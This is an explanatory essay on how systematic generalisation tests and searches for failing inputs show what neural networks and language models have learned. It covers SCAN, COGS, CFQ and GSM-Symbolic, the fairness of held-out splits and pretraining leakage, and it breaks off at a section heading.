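# What systematic generalisation tests and searches for failing inputs show about what a model has learned

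## What does it mean to say that a model has learned a rule?

Engineers train a machine-learning system on many examples, each pairing an input with the right output. An automatic procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match those in the examples, so engineers do not write down how it should add two numbers or translate a sentence. When the result works well, people tend to say that the system has learned the rule behind the examples. Researchers test that statement mainly by keeping whole kinds of input out of the examples and then trying the system on them, or by searching for inputs on which it goes wrong. People use "has learned the rule" for at least four different claims, and what either method can establish depends on which one they mean.

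### Models, rules and in-distribution tests

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has set. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another and the parameters set the strength of each connection. The training distribution determines which inputs can appear in training and how often. A rule is a function that gives the right answer for every input in some domain. For example, addition is a rule whose domain is all pairs of whole numbers, which is unbounded because the numbers can have any length.

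Training, by contrast, is always finite. Suppose developers train a model on 100,000 sums, picking both numbers in each sum at random from 0 to 999, a range that allows a million different pairs. For an in-distribution test, they pick fresh pairs in the same way and count the right answers. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, describe this as standard practice in the field. Researchers split a dataset at random into a training part and a test part, and use the test score as a proxy for the ability to generalise. Geiger and colleagues think this method is fine for many purposes but cannot reveal whether a network has acquired "a global solution to a target function", since a network may memorise parts of the training set and learn an approximation that happens to work on the test.

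The score also depends on how often each sort of input comes up. Only 100 of the million pairs consist of two one-digit numbers, so a model that got all of those wrong could still be right on 99.99 per cent of the distribution. A random test can also miss errors on rare carries. In column addition, a carry arises where two digits add up to ten or more, and it continues through any column whose digits add up to exactly nine. A model might add ten-digit strings correctly except when a carry has to pass through five such columns in a row, in which case it loses the carry. It would get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. But only about one random pair in 44,000 contains such a carry, so the model would have about a 98 per cent chance of a perfect score on a test of 1,000 random pairs.

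### Four claims

The four claims, in rough order of strength, are these:

1. The model is accurate, to some stated degree, on inputs that come from a stated source.
2. The model is accurate on a stated kind of held-out input, for instance four-digit sums when training stopped at three digits.
3. The model is correct on every input in the domain.
4. The model computes its answers by a particular procedure, or with a particular kind of internal representation.

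The order is only rough. A model that is correct on every input will also be correct on any sample, held out or not. But a model could in principle do well on a held-out kind of input and badly on the ordinary kind, and following a procedure guarantees right answers only if the procedure is sound and the model carries it out without mistakes.

A lookup table separates claim 1 from claim 3. Let the table store the answers to all million pairs of numbers below 1,000. On any test from that range it scores 100 per cent, and it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. (A table of the training sums alone would fail on every pair outside them, so an in-distribution test with really new pairs does catch the crudest memorising. It cannot catch a table, or an approximation, that covers the whole range.)

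The carrying procedure that children learn at school starts at the right-hand column, adds the two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, passes on the carry and moves one column left. Each step is the same however long the numbers are, so the procedure is correct for numbers of any length. Like the million-entry table, it relies on stored sums, but it stores only the hundred sums of two single digits and reuses them in every column.

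A model that adds every pair of numbers correctly could be using any of several procedures. One can also add by counting up from the first number as many times as the second number requires, or by converting both numbers to binary, adding them, and converting the result back. All of these methods give the same answer to every sum, so the answers alone can't show which one a model uses. This is the gap between claim 3 and claim 4. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that the gap should not matter for most purposes. In their view, a giant table of memorised problems is not competent at addition, but a network with a general algorithm is, even if no human uses that algorithm. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of treating any departure from the human method as proof that a model's solution lacks generality.

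Much of the disagreement about neural networks comes from confusing these claims. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, trace part of it to the word "compositional". A language is compositional if the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. They point out that this principle is empty without further conditions, because one can treat every expression as a single part with its own meaning, as in a lookup table. It is also unclear whether the principle requires a model only to give the right answers or to reach them in a certain way. Results can differ sharply depending on which claim is tested. Hupkes and colleagues recount how models scored almost perfectly on random test examples from SCAN, a small artificial command language, but very poorly on longer outputs and on new uses of a word.

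### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) held that how a system reaches its answers matters a great deal, even when the answers are right. They criticised connectionism, the proposal that networks of simple linked units are the right theory of human thought. They defended the older "Classical" view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols that have parts, as a sentence has words, through operations that depend on how the parts fit together.

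Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued from productivity. A person's knowledge of a language covers an unbounded number of sentences, just as knowledge of addition covers an unbounded number of sums, and they argued that a finite mind could manage this only by building large expressions out of small ones. But the premise is an idealisation, since nobody actually understands more than finitely many sentences, and leading connectionists did not accept it. So Fodor and Pylyshyn turned to a weaker premise that they thought nobody could plausibly deny, which is that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Learning from a phrase book would not connect abilities in this way, because one can memorise a phrase about Granny's cat without knowing how to say the same of Uncle Arthur's. They used the term "systematicity" to mean that human abilities come in clusters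 of related abilities.

If the two sentences, and the two thoughts behind them, are built from the same parts by the same rules, we would expect the clustering. In a connectionist network as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, each thought corresponds to a node without internal structure, so a network can have the node for one thought and lack the node for the other. The architecture allows a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Since there are no such minds, they concluded, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a Classical system might run on one.

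Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw the reply that a connectionist could build only networks that have a node for "a stands in relation R to b" whenever they have one for "b stands in relation R to a". Such networks would behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the theory has to supply a mechanism that enforces this pattern, not just stipulate it. They were asking what explains systematic behaviour, and building a network that displays it does not answer that question.

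Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to implement the language is a list. A speaker with the list makes no mistakes, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences rather than just three. The list makes claim 3 true on a very small domain, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a version of claim 4 that would explain why claim 3 is true.

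Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes networks without structured representations, although connectionists had already tried many times to build them in. This objection weakens the conclusion about networks but doesn't remove the need for an explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can be rigged to accept some combinations and refuse others. Rigging it requires extra rules, so the Classical explanation works only "by default".

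Later researchers turned the argument's examples into tests of behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that many such tests are presented as addressing Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge but measure only a model's behaviour. In their view, a network would overcome the challenge if it behaved systematically on a sound test and demonstrably lacked systematic representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas would presumably still want to know why such networks behave systematically. On both views, a test score alone cannot show that a network has overcome the challenge.

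### Competence and performance

Taken literally, Claim 3 is false of every physical adder, because no person, calculator or network can return a sum with more digits than it has room for. Linguists had faced the same difficulty with sentences that are grammatical but too tangled to follow. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) dealt with it by distinguishing competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations, where limited memory, distraction and error also have an effect. Later authors have adopted this distinction.

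Talk of "knowledge" may seem to assume what is in question when the subject is a machine, so Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction between performance and competence without it. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats passes without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Their closest parallel in a machine comes from small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a network can already contain a circuit for the general solution while leftover memorised answers still worsen its test results.

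Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested distinguishing a lack of competence from a lack of resources by relaxing the constraint on resources and seeing whether performance improves. If a person does better with more time or with pencil and paper, it is natural to attribute the earlier failure to memory or attention. They argued that the distinction makes sense for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, because one can lengthen its memory tape without changing its program. They denied that it makes sense for a network, where adding units changes the structure. Present-day language models weaken this contrast between Turing machines and networks. Millière and Rathkopf note that the same model can go from failing a task to succeeding when it is allowed to write out a longer chain of intermediate steps. The written text serves roughly the same purpose as the tape, and the model's parameters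 don't change.

Researchers disagree about whether models have a competence distinct from their performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) describes this debate and proposes that those who make the distinction look for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and for performance in its answers to prompts. The proposal suits grammar, where one can compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence, but it is less clear how it would apply to a sum that takes many steps. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair for critics to excuse human errors as mere performance while demanding near-perfect scores from a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against concluding from a single passed or failed test that a model has or lacks a capacity.

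However, a defender of a model could excuse every error as a slip of performance, which would leave claim 3 with no content. Naming the excusable limits in advance prevents this. For example, an error can refute the claim that a model is correct on all pairs of numbers of up to fifty digits when it has room to write out the working.

### The two methods

In a systematic generalisation test, researchers leave certain combinations, structures or lengths of input out of training, while including their parts, and then test the model on them. Geiger and colleagues give the example of testing a model on a particular adjective-noun pair when the training set contains the adjective with other nouns and the noun with other adjectives, but never the pair. For addition, developers might leave out every sum that has a 7 above an 8 in the tens column. The model cannot then get those sums right by remembering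 them. When the test inputs are longer than any in training, researchers call this length generalisation. The result bears directly on claim 2 for the kind of input held out, but any stronger conclusion needs further argument.

Someone searching for failing inputs usually starts with a finished model, often one with an excellent score on an ordinary test, and chooses inputs to make it fail. Geiger and colleagues call this adversarial or challenge testing and describe its products as examples that fool the best models but are natural for humans. The searcher needs an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an answer is right. A pocket calculator or a few lines of code will do for addition, but finding an oracle for translation is harder. The searcher doesn't have to wait for a rare input to turn up by chance. Someone who suspects that a model mishandles carries can test it on 9,999,999,999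 + 1.

Either method may find a failing input, and a single one within the stated limits refutes claim 3. It barely weakens claim 1, since a model that is wrong on one pair in 44,000 is still more than 99.99 per cent accurate. It need not refute claim 4 either, because someone who makes a slip while using the carrying procedure is still using it. Successes are less conclusive. On a small finite domain a tester can check every input, since a computer can do a million sums quickly. On an unbounded domain any list of successes, however long, is compatible with rival rules that agree with the intended rule on every input so far but differ from it somewhere else. The best-known example is "quus", a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Addition that loses the long carries is another, and most random tests of a thousand sums would not distinguish it from correct addition.

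## How is a systematic generalisation test built?

To keep certain combinations out of training, a researcher has to know exactly what the training examples contain. Most systematic generalisation tests therefore use a small artificial language that a short program can generate. The same program computes the right answers, so it also serves as the oracle. Until about 2020, researchers ran these tests on small networks that learned a single task from scratch. Those networks' scores are now out of date, because later methods solve some of the tests and present language models learn from far more text.

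### SCAN and its three splits

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a dataset in which each input is a simple English command and each output is the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "and" joins two commands, and "after" joins two commands that are carried out in reverse order. The language has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, so a large enough lookup table could cover all of it.

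Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations and trained each five times on each split.

The random split used 80 per cent of the commands for training and the rest for testing. One test command was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". Both halves of it appeared in other commands in the training set. The second half, for instance, appeared in "jump right twice after walk around right thrice". The best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right, and a network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still scored about 93 per cent. The random split is an in-distribution test, and it supports claim 1.

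For the length split, Lake and Baroni divided the commands by how many actions each one requires. They put all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions in the training set and the remaining 3,920, which need between 24 and 48, in the test set. "Jump around left twice" takes 16 actions, so it is in the training set, while "jump around left thrice" takes 24 and is in the test set. The test answers are longer than any in training, although no command in either set has more than nine words. The best network averaged 20.8 per cent on the test. Some of its errors came from stopping too early, and its score rose to 60.2 per cent when they told it how long the answer should be.

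In the added-primitive split, the training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, but they contain the other verbs in all their combinations, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test consists of the longer commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of them right. When Lake and Baroni held out the combinations of "turn left" in the same way, the best score was about 90 per cent. The reason seems to be that the networks were trained on the left-turn action in many contexts, since it also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, whereas the action JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Two splits with similar inputs can therefore differ greatly in difficulty because their training outputs differ.

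Even when the networks scored 90 per cent, their errors were systematic, not random slips in applying a rule they had learned. In a typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine in a person who understands the words.

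Lake and Baroni also added some longer "jump" commands to training. The network got 4.1 per cent of the remaining ones right after training with 4 of them, 15.3 per cent with 8, 70.2 per cent with 16 and 89.9 per cent with 32. So the network could generalise, but it needed many examples, whereas a learner that applies a rule to any verb would have needed only "jump" on its own.

### Five tests of compositionality

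Hupkes and colleagues listed five properties people may mean when they call a system compositional, and designed a test for each. The tests use PCFG SET, a language of string-editing instructions. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. The instruction "echo remove_first D K , E F" gives E F F, because "remove_first" drops the first of the two strings and "echo" then doubles the last letter of what remains. Instructions can contain other instructions to any depth, so the number of possible instructions is unlimited.

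The study trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The convolutional network combines neighbouring words in small windows. In the Transformer, the design behind current language models, each word can draw directly on every other word. On an ordinary in-distribution test, the three scored 79, 85 and 92 per cent respectively.

| Test | What the tester does | What it would catch | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
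|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Leaves four pairs of adjacent functions out of training and tests on them | A network that has learned common pairs as single units | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Trains on instructions with up to eight functions and tests on nine or more | A network whose method works only at familiar lengths | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Swaps a function's name for a synonym that occurs in training only in the simplest instructions | A network that ties a word's meaning to the contexts in which it occurred | 60% | 58% | 90% |
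| Localism | Makes the network solve the innermost part first and feeds its answer back in | A network that does not build its answer from the answers to the parts | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Puts rare exceptions to the rule into training | A network that memorises each example separately | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The percentages measure different things. For systematicity and productivity, they are the share of answers that are correct. For substitutivity and localism, they are the share of cases in which the network's two answers match, whether or not they are correct. For overgeneralisation, the percentage is the highest share of exceptions that the network answered according to the general rule at any point in training. A high percentage is evidence that the network learned the rule, because a network that only memorised its examples would not apply the rule to the exceptions.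 But no particular percentage is ideal, because a good learner should eventually learn the exceptions too.

The Transformer scores 92 per cent on the ordinary test but 72 per cent on the systematicity test. The drop is surprising because the ordinary test also consists of instructions the network has not seen. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks may treat frequent pairs of functions as units. That approach would work well until a test contained a pair missing from training.

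Long instructions give any network more chances to go wrong, so the productivity test needed a control. Hupkes and colleagues compared the tested networks with others that had seen some long instructions in training. The networks that had seen none did worse at almost every length, so the difficulty of long instructions could not explain the whole drop in performance.

The 90 per cent figure for substitutivity doesn't by itself show that the network treats the two words as synonyms, because it can also give the same answer to two versions of an instruction by getting both right. When Hupkes and colleagues looked only at cases with at least one wrong answer, the Transformer's two answers agreed 34 per cent of the time.

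In the localism test, a typical network could solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answers are identical. No string in training had more than five letters. If the network had applied "echo" first and "reverse" second, it would have had to reverse a six-letter string in both cases. This result bears on claim 4 more than the other results do, because the test compares a network's answers with those a particular procedure would give. However, Hupkes and colleagues did not tune their networks for the task, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about the three designs.

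### CFQ, COGS and gSCAN

In SCAN and PCFG SET, the researchers chose by hand what to hold out. Keysers and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the difference between the training and test sets instead, and built CFQ, a collection of English questions paired with database queries, to try this. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) explain in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that the method distinguishes atoms, the basic elements of the examples, from compounds, the combinations of atoms. In a good split, the training and test sets have almost the same distribution of atoms but very different distributions of compounds.

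The divergence between the two sides is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in training, qₖ is its share in the test, and the sum runs over all items. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

In a language with only four commands, "walk twice", "walk thrice", "jump twice" and "jump thrice", the training set could be half "walk twice" and half "jump thrice", and the test set half "walk thrice" and half "jump twice". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 0. No command occurs in both sets, so every term in the compound sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

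If each of the two test commands also makes up 10 per cent of training, and each of the other two makes up 40 per cent, the atom divergence remains 0, but the compound divergence falls to 1 − 2 × (0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9), or about 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would be 0.55. The small exponent makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. Even if each test command made up only 1 per cent of training, the compound divergence would be about 0.32.

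Keysers and colleagues found that the accuracy of Transformers fell as compound divergence rose. But the measure uses only the inputs or only the outputs, so it doesn't reflect how hard it is to map inputs to outputs. Moisio and colleagues dispute that compound divergence explains why these tests are difficult, because they and others have found that more varied training data help networks generalise.

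COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas when the sentences are new in one of two ways. In a lexical test, a familiar word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of the sentence in training and becomes the object in the test. In a structural test, a type of phrase appears in a new position. Training contains sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" is the object, and the test contains sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned", where a phrase of the same type is the subject. Moisio and colleagues report that Transformers score close to 100 per cent on many of the lexical tests but 0 per cent on the original version of this structural test.

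In gSCAN, the network receives a command and a picture of a small grid of objects, so the right actions depend on where things are. In one split, a red square is never the target during training, although other red objects and other squares are. Ruis and colleagues, who introduced gSCAN in 2020, reported that their networks failed on most of the held-out combinations.

### Do the training data determine the answers?

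We learn little about a network from a low score on a systematic generalisation test if the training examples do not determine the held-out answers. More than one rule fits any finite set of examples, so whoever builds the test has to state an assumption and check that the training data and the assumption together determine those answers.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, defined this condition precisely and called it fairness. They assume that each answer can be worked out along a tree, as in arithmetic, where each step applies a function to the results of the steps below it. They then imagine a simple learner that knows the tree, sees the correct result of every step in every training example, and memorises what each function returns for each input. A training set is fair if this learner can then answer everything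 correctly, which it can if training has shown it every function with every input that the function can receive.

They illustrate this with eight logical sentences of the form "if X then Y". Here X is "true" or "false", and Y is one of those two words with either "not" or a word that changes nothing in front of it. Let us use "indeed" for the latter. A fair split trains on these four sentences:

- if true then indeed false
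- if true then not false
- if false then not true
- if false then indeed true

The training sentences include "not" and "indeed" with both inputs, and "if … then" with all four combinations of true and false. The held-out sentence "if true then not true" can be worked out from these. The third training sentence shows that "not true" is false, and the first shows that "if true then false" is false, so the held-out sentence is false. The other three held-out sentences work in the same way.

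An unfair split could train on six of the eight sentences and hold out the two that contain "not true". The learner would get more examples but never see what "not" does to "true". If "not" always returned "true", all six training sentences would keep their correct values, but "if true then not true" would be true instead of false. A network that answered "true" for that sentence would therefore be consistent with its training data. Geiger and colleagues found the same flaw in published tests of logical inference, including one by Bowman (2013) that withheld every example of certain pairs of quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

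They then built a much larger fair test, in which a network has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The simple learner solved it perfectly. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent, while two networks whose structure matched the tree scored 80 and 90 per cent. Missing information can't explain the low scores, because the networks, like the simple learner, were given the correct results of the intermediate steps during training. When trained without those results, all the networks failed, but the task is then no longer fair in this sense.

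Whether SCAN's "jump" split is fair depends on how the learner is assumed to generalise. The split is unfair to a learner that memorises what "twice" does to each action separately, because that learner has never seen "twice" applied to JUMP. Lake and Baroni thought the training data were sufficient because they show what "twice" does to every other verb. Their argument also assumes that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", and they conceded that a network may have too little evidence for that.

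Moisio and colleagues accept that Geiger's condition is sufficient, but argue that it is too strict to be a requirement. It would rule out all the structural tests in COGS, even though people can easily understand a subject with a structure they have never met in that position. They also added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to the training sentences. When the phrases appeared both as subjects and as objects, the score on sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned" rose from 0 to 32 per cent on average, though it varied widely between runs. Adding them only as subjects gave a score of 0.2 per cent. They conclude that the networks had to be trained on different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions before they would treat them as interchangeable.

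This supports a looser condition, which allows any assumption that the builder states. For the COGS test, the assumption would be that any noun phrase can be a subject or an object. Together, the training data and this assumption determine the answers. A network that fails the test has not generalised in line with the assumption. This is a real finding about the network, but it is less damning than failure on a test that the simple learner could pass.

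### Separating novelty from difficulty

Held-out examples are often harder than the training examples as well as new. SCAN's length split has this problem, since a network has more chances to make a mistake in a sequence of 48 actions than in one of 20. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) avoids it by using a task in which the answers need not change. A network receives a logical formula with up to five variables and has to find any true or false values for them that make the formula true. Different formulas can have the same solutions. For example, "not (a or b)" is true in the same cases as "(not a) and (not b)". Langedijk and colleagues could therefore rewrite the training formulas so that "not" never applied directly to "or", without changing the distribution of answers.

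Every type of network that Langedijk and colleagues trained got at least 87 per cent right on a standard test, but a complete assignment picked at random would solve a formula in their data half the time on average. Most of the networks could also handle most of the unseen patterns. However, when the unseen pattern was "not" applied to another operator, ordinary Transformers failed even on the simplest formulas that contained it. Langedijk and colleagues infer that these networks had to learn negation separately for each operator. Networks with some built-in structure did better in two cases out of three but still lagged behind on the new patterns. The answers were neither longer nor more varied than in training, so output length cannot explain the failures.

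Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) object in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that the usual tests are too easy in other ways. They argue that in SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET, the input already specifies which operations to perform and in what order. In gSCAN, the route is usually obvious once the network has found the target. The parts also barely interfere with one another, and many tests check only whether a network can handle longer sequences.

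In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network receives two boards of 36 digits and must propose a series of moves that turns one into the other. A move shifts or swaps a row or column, or rotates a block of four cells, so later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones. The oracle carries out the proposed moves and accepts any series that reaches the target. Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers on 30 million examples that needed up to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6 per cent of a standard test set, which also included some longer problems, but only 55.3 per cent of the TranSGrid problems, many of which contain groups of moves whose effects largely cancel. It solved 15.8 per cent of the hardest third. Most of that third needs more moves than any training example, so length explains part of the low score. But the network solved only 54.3 per cent of the middle third, which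 needs five to eight moves, and Qi and colleagues found a gap between the two test sets even at lengths within the training range.

They then made two easier versions, one that limited how far moves could interfere and one that gave the network all the moves except the last. In both, scores returned to roughly the level of the standard test. Qi and colleagues conclude that a full test of systematic generalisation has to make the network infer how actions interact and work backwards from a goal to the actions. This is a convincing criticism of what SCAN and its successors cover. It's less clear that a network that fails at TranSGrid lacks systematicity, because finding eight moves that reach a given board is a search problem, and someone who knows exactly what every move does might fail at it too. SCAN requires no search, so anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can carry out "jump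 twice".

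## What counts as held out for a model trained on most of the web?

Lake and Baroni trained their networks only on SCAN, so leaving "jump twice" out of the training set ensured that the networks had never seen it. Current language models are first pretrained to predict words in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. To test such a model on SCAN or COGS, researchers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on the benchmark's examples, or put some of the examples in the prompt. The benchmark's training file then contains only a tiny part of what the model has seen, so leaving a combination out of the file no longer ensures that it is new to the model.

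Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, examined how this affects COGS. COGS relies on the model having encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject, in a single training sentence. They studied T5, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, and that text very likely also uses "hedgehog" as an object. They compared the problem to Jean Berko's well-known 1958 experiment, in which she showed children a made-up creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them were called. Because the word was invented, a child who answered "wugs" couldn't be remembering the plural, as a child asked about slugs could be.

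Kim and colleagues argue that COGS tests something different in a model pretrained on web text, even if the logical formulas it requires are new to the model. It can then show whether the model adapts to a new task when some words are rare in the fine-tuning data. The original question was whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" can thereby understand "Y saw X", and this can't be tested in a model that has already read plenty of both.

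### Replacing the held-out words of COGS

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of replacement for the 21 words that COGS restricts to certain positions. One was invented strings such as "bahufowu", which the model splits into shorter pieces already in its vocabulary. They checked that these strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. The other was new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and they tried several starting values for it.

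They also tested the replacement words in new sentences where each word kept its grammatical position from training. For example, if "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it was a subject here too.

| Restricted words | Whole held-out set | Same words, new positions | Same words, familiar positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
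| New embeddings, random start | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New embeddings, other starts | 6% | 7% | 38–40% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. The fall of 14 to 19 points with invented strings shows that the original score depended on T5 knowing the words. But in the last column, T5 had at least as much trouble with the strings in familiar positions as in new ones, so this version gives no sign that it had trouble moving a word to a new position.

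The new embeddings do produce a large gap between the positions. However, a small version of T5 scored 75 per cent in this test with no pretraining and only 28 per cent with full pretraining. Pretraining somehow made the model worse at using new embeddings, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for a person learning a word. So we can't tell from either version what T5 would have scored if it had never read about hedgehogs.

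Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, similarly replaced words in SCAN's "turn left" split and in GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography. The scores of pretrained models fell sharply, but those of networks trained from scratch did not. A network trained from scratch has no prior experience of any word, so invented words should be no harder for it to learn than real ones.

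Pretraining also helps in ways other than exposing a model to the held-out words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also raised scores on SCAN and COGS considerably. Exposure doesn't guarantee success either. On SCAN's "jump" split, Sun and colleagues measured 95 per cent for T5 but 0.4 per cent for BART, although BART is also pretrained and must have read the word "jump" very often.

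### How present models score on SCAN and COGS

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the right answer token by token, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. Across both models and both methods, scores were 12 to 23 per cent on SCAN's length split, 69 to 79 per cent on its "turn left" split, 81 to 84 per cent on COGS and 79 to 84 per cent on CFQ. Reinforcement learning usually added a few points, and its largest gain was on the length split, where it raised Llama's score from 12 to 23 per cent.

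Those figures are little or no better than much older ones. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent networks did about as well on the length split in 2018 and better on "turn left", and T5 already had 83 per cent on COGS. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lake and Baroni's networks were the best of many they tried. It is also a poor guide to the leading systems of 2026, which are much stronger than these two and can write out their working or run code. Still, pretraining on trillions of words has not made SCAN's length split easy for a model that has to produce the answer directly. Fu and Liu kept the original English words, so Kim and colleagues' objection applies to these COGS scores as well.

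The total score for COGS also hides the gap between its lexical and structural tests. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier results of nearly 90 per cent on the lexical tests and nearly 0 on the structural ones. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) similarly describes one COGS task on which models generally succeed and another on which no current model has any success. Leakage can't explain this pattern by itself. English text contains many subjects like "the pizza in the oven", but training on them has not been enough for models to produce the right formulas. The pattern also shows a limit of invented words as a remedy, since they control which words a model has seen but not which structures.

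A good score on one such test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits and measured how closely each pair of splits agreed on the ranking, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The average agreement was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7. Agreement was low even between length splits of different datasets, averaging 0.16.

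### Problems regenerated from templates

A tester can change the details of an arithmetic word problem while keeping its structure. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school problems from 2021, so a recent model may well have been trained on them and their answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates to make GSM-Symbolic. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template specifies the variables, the constraints on them and a step-by-step solution. If Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils, a program can change the problem so that Omar has 4 boxes of 15 and gives away 7, then use the template's solution to compute the correct answer.

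Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem and found that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. They concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. They attribute the decline to learned patterns alone in only 2 models.

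This seriously weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other models had no drop. With only 100 original problems to compare against, a fall of a few points is hard to tell from chance. The models were also all fairly small and are now old. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) still reports a drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic in three small models. Llama-3.1-8B got 52.9 per cent of the variants right before further training and 79.6 per cent after training that focused on how the quantities in a problem are related. The test is nearly too easy for larger models. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o scored so high on both versions that its experiments had to use harder problems.

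Later variants change more. Długosz and colleagues list GSM-Ranges (2025), which uses much larger numbers, and GSM-Identity (2026), which rewrites problems into equivalent ones. *LPDS* extends the lists of names and objects but keeps the original number ranges, so it presumably has the same shift towards larger numbers.

All template methods vary a problem's surface more easily than its structure. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) picks from a fixed set of templates and resamples only the numbers and names. A model that had learned a separate procedure for each template could answer every question correctly and still fail on a school problem that fits none of them. Since the GSM-Symbolic templates are public, a developer could also generate any amount of training data from them. A high score rules out memorised answers and supports claim 2 for new numbers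 in familiar problems.

### Private tests, invented worlds and tests without a split

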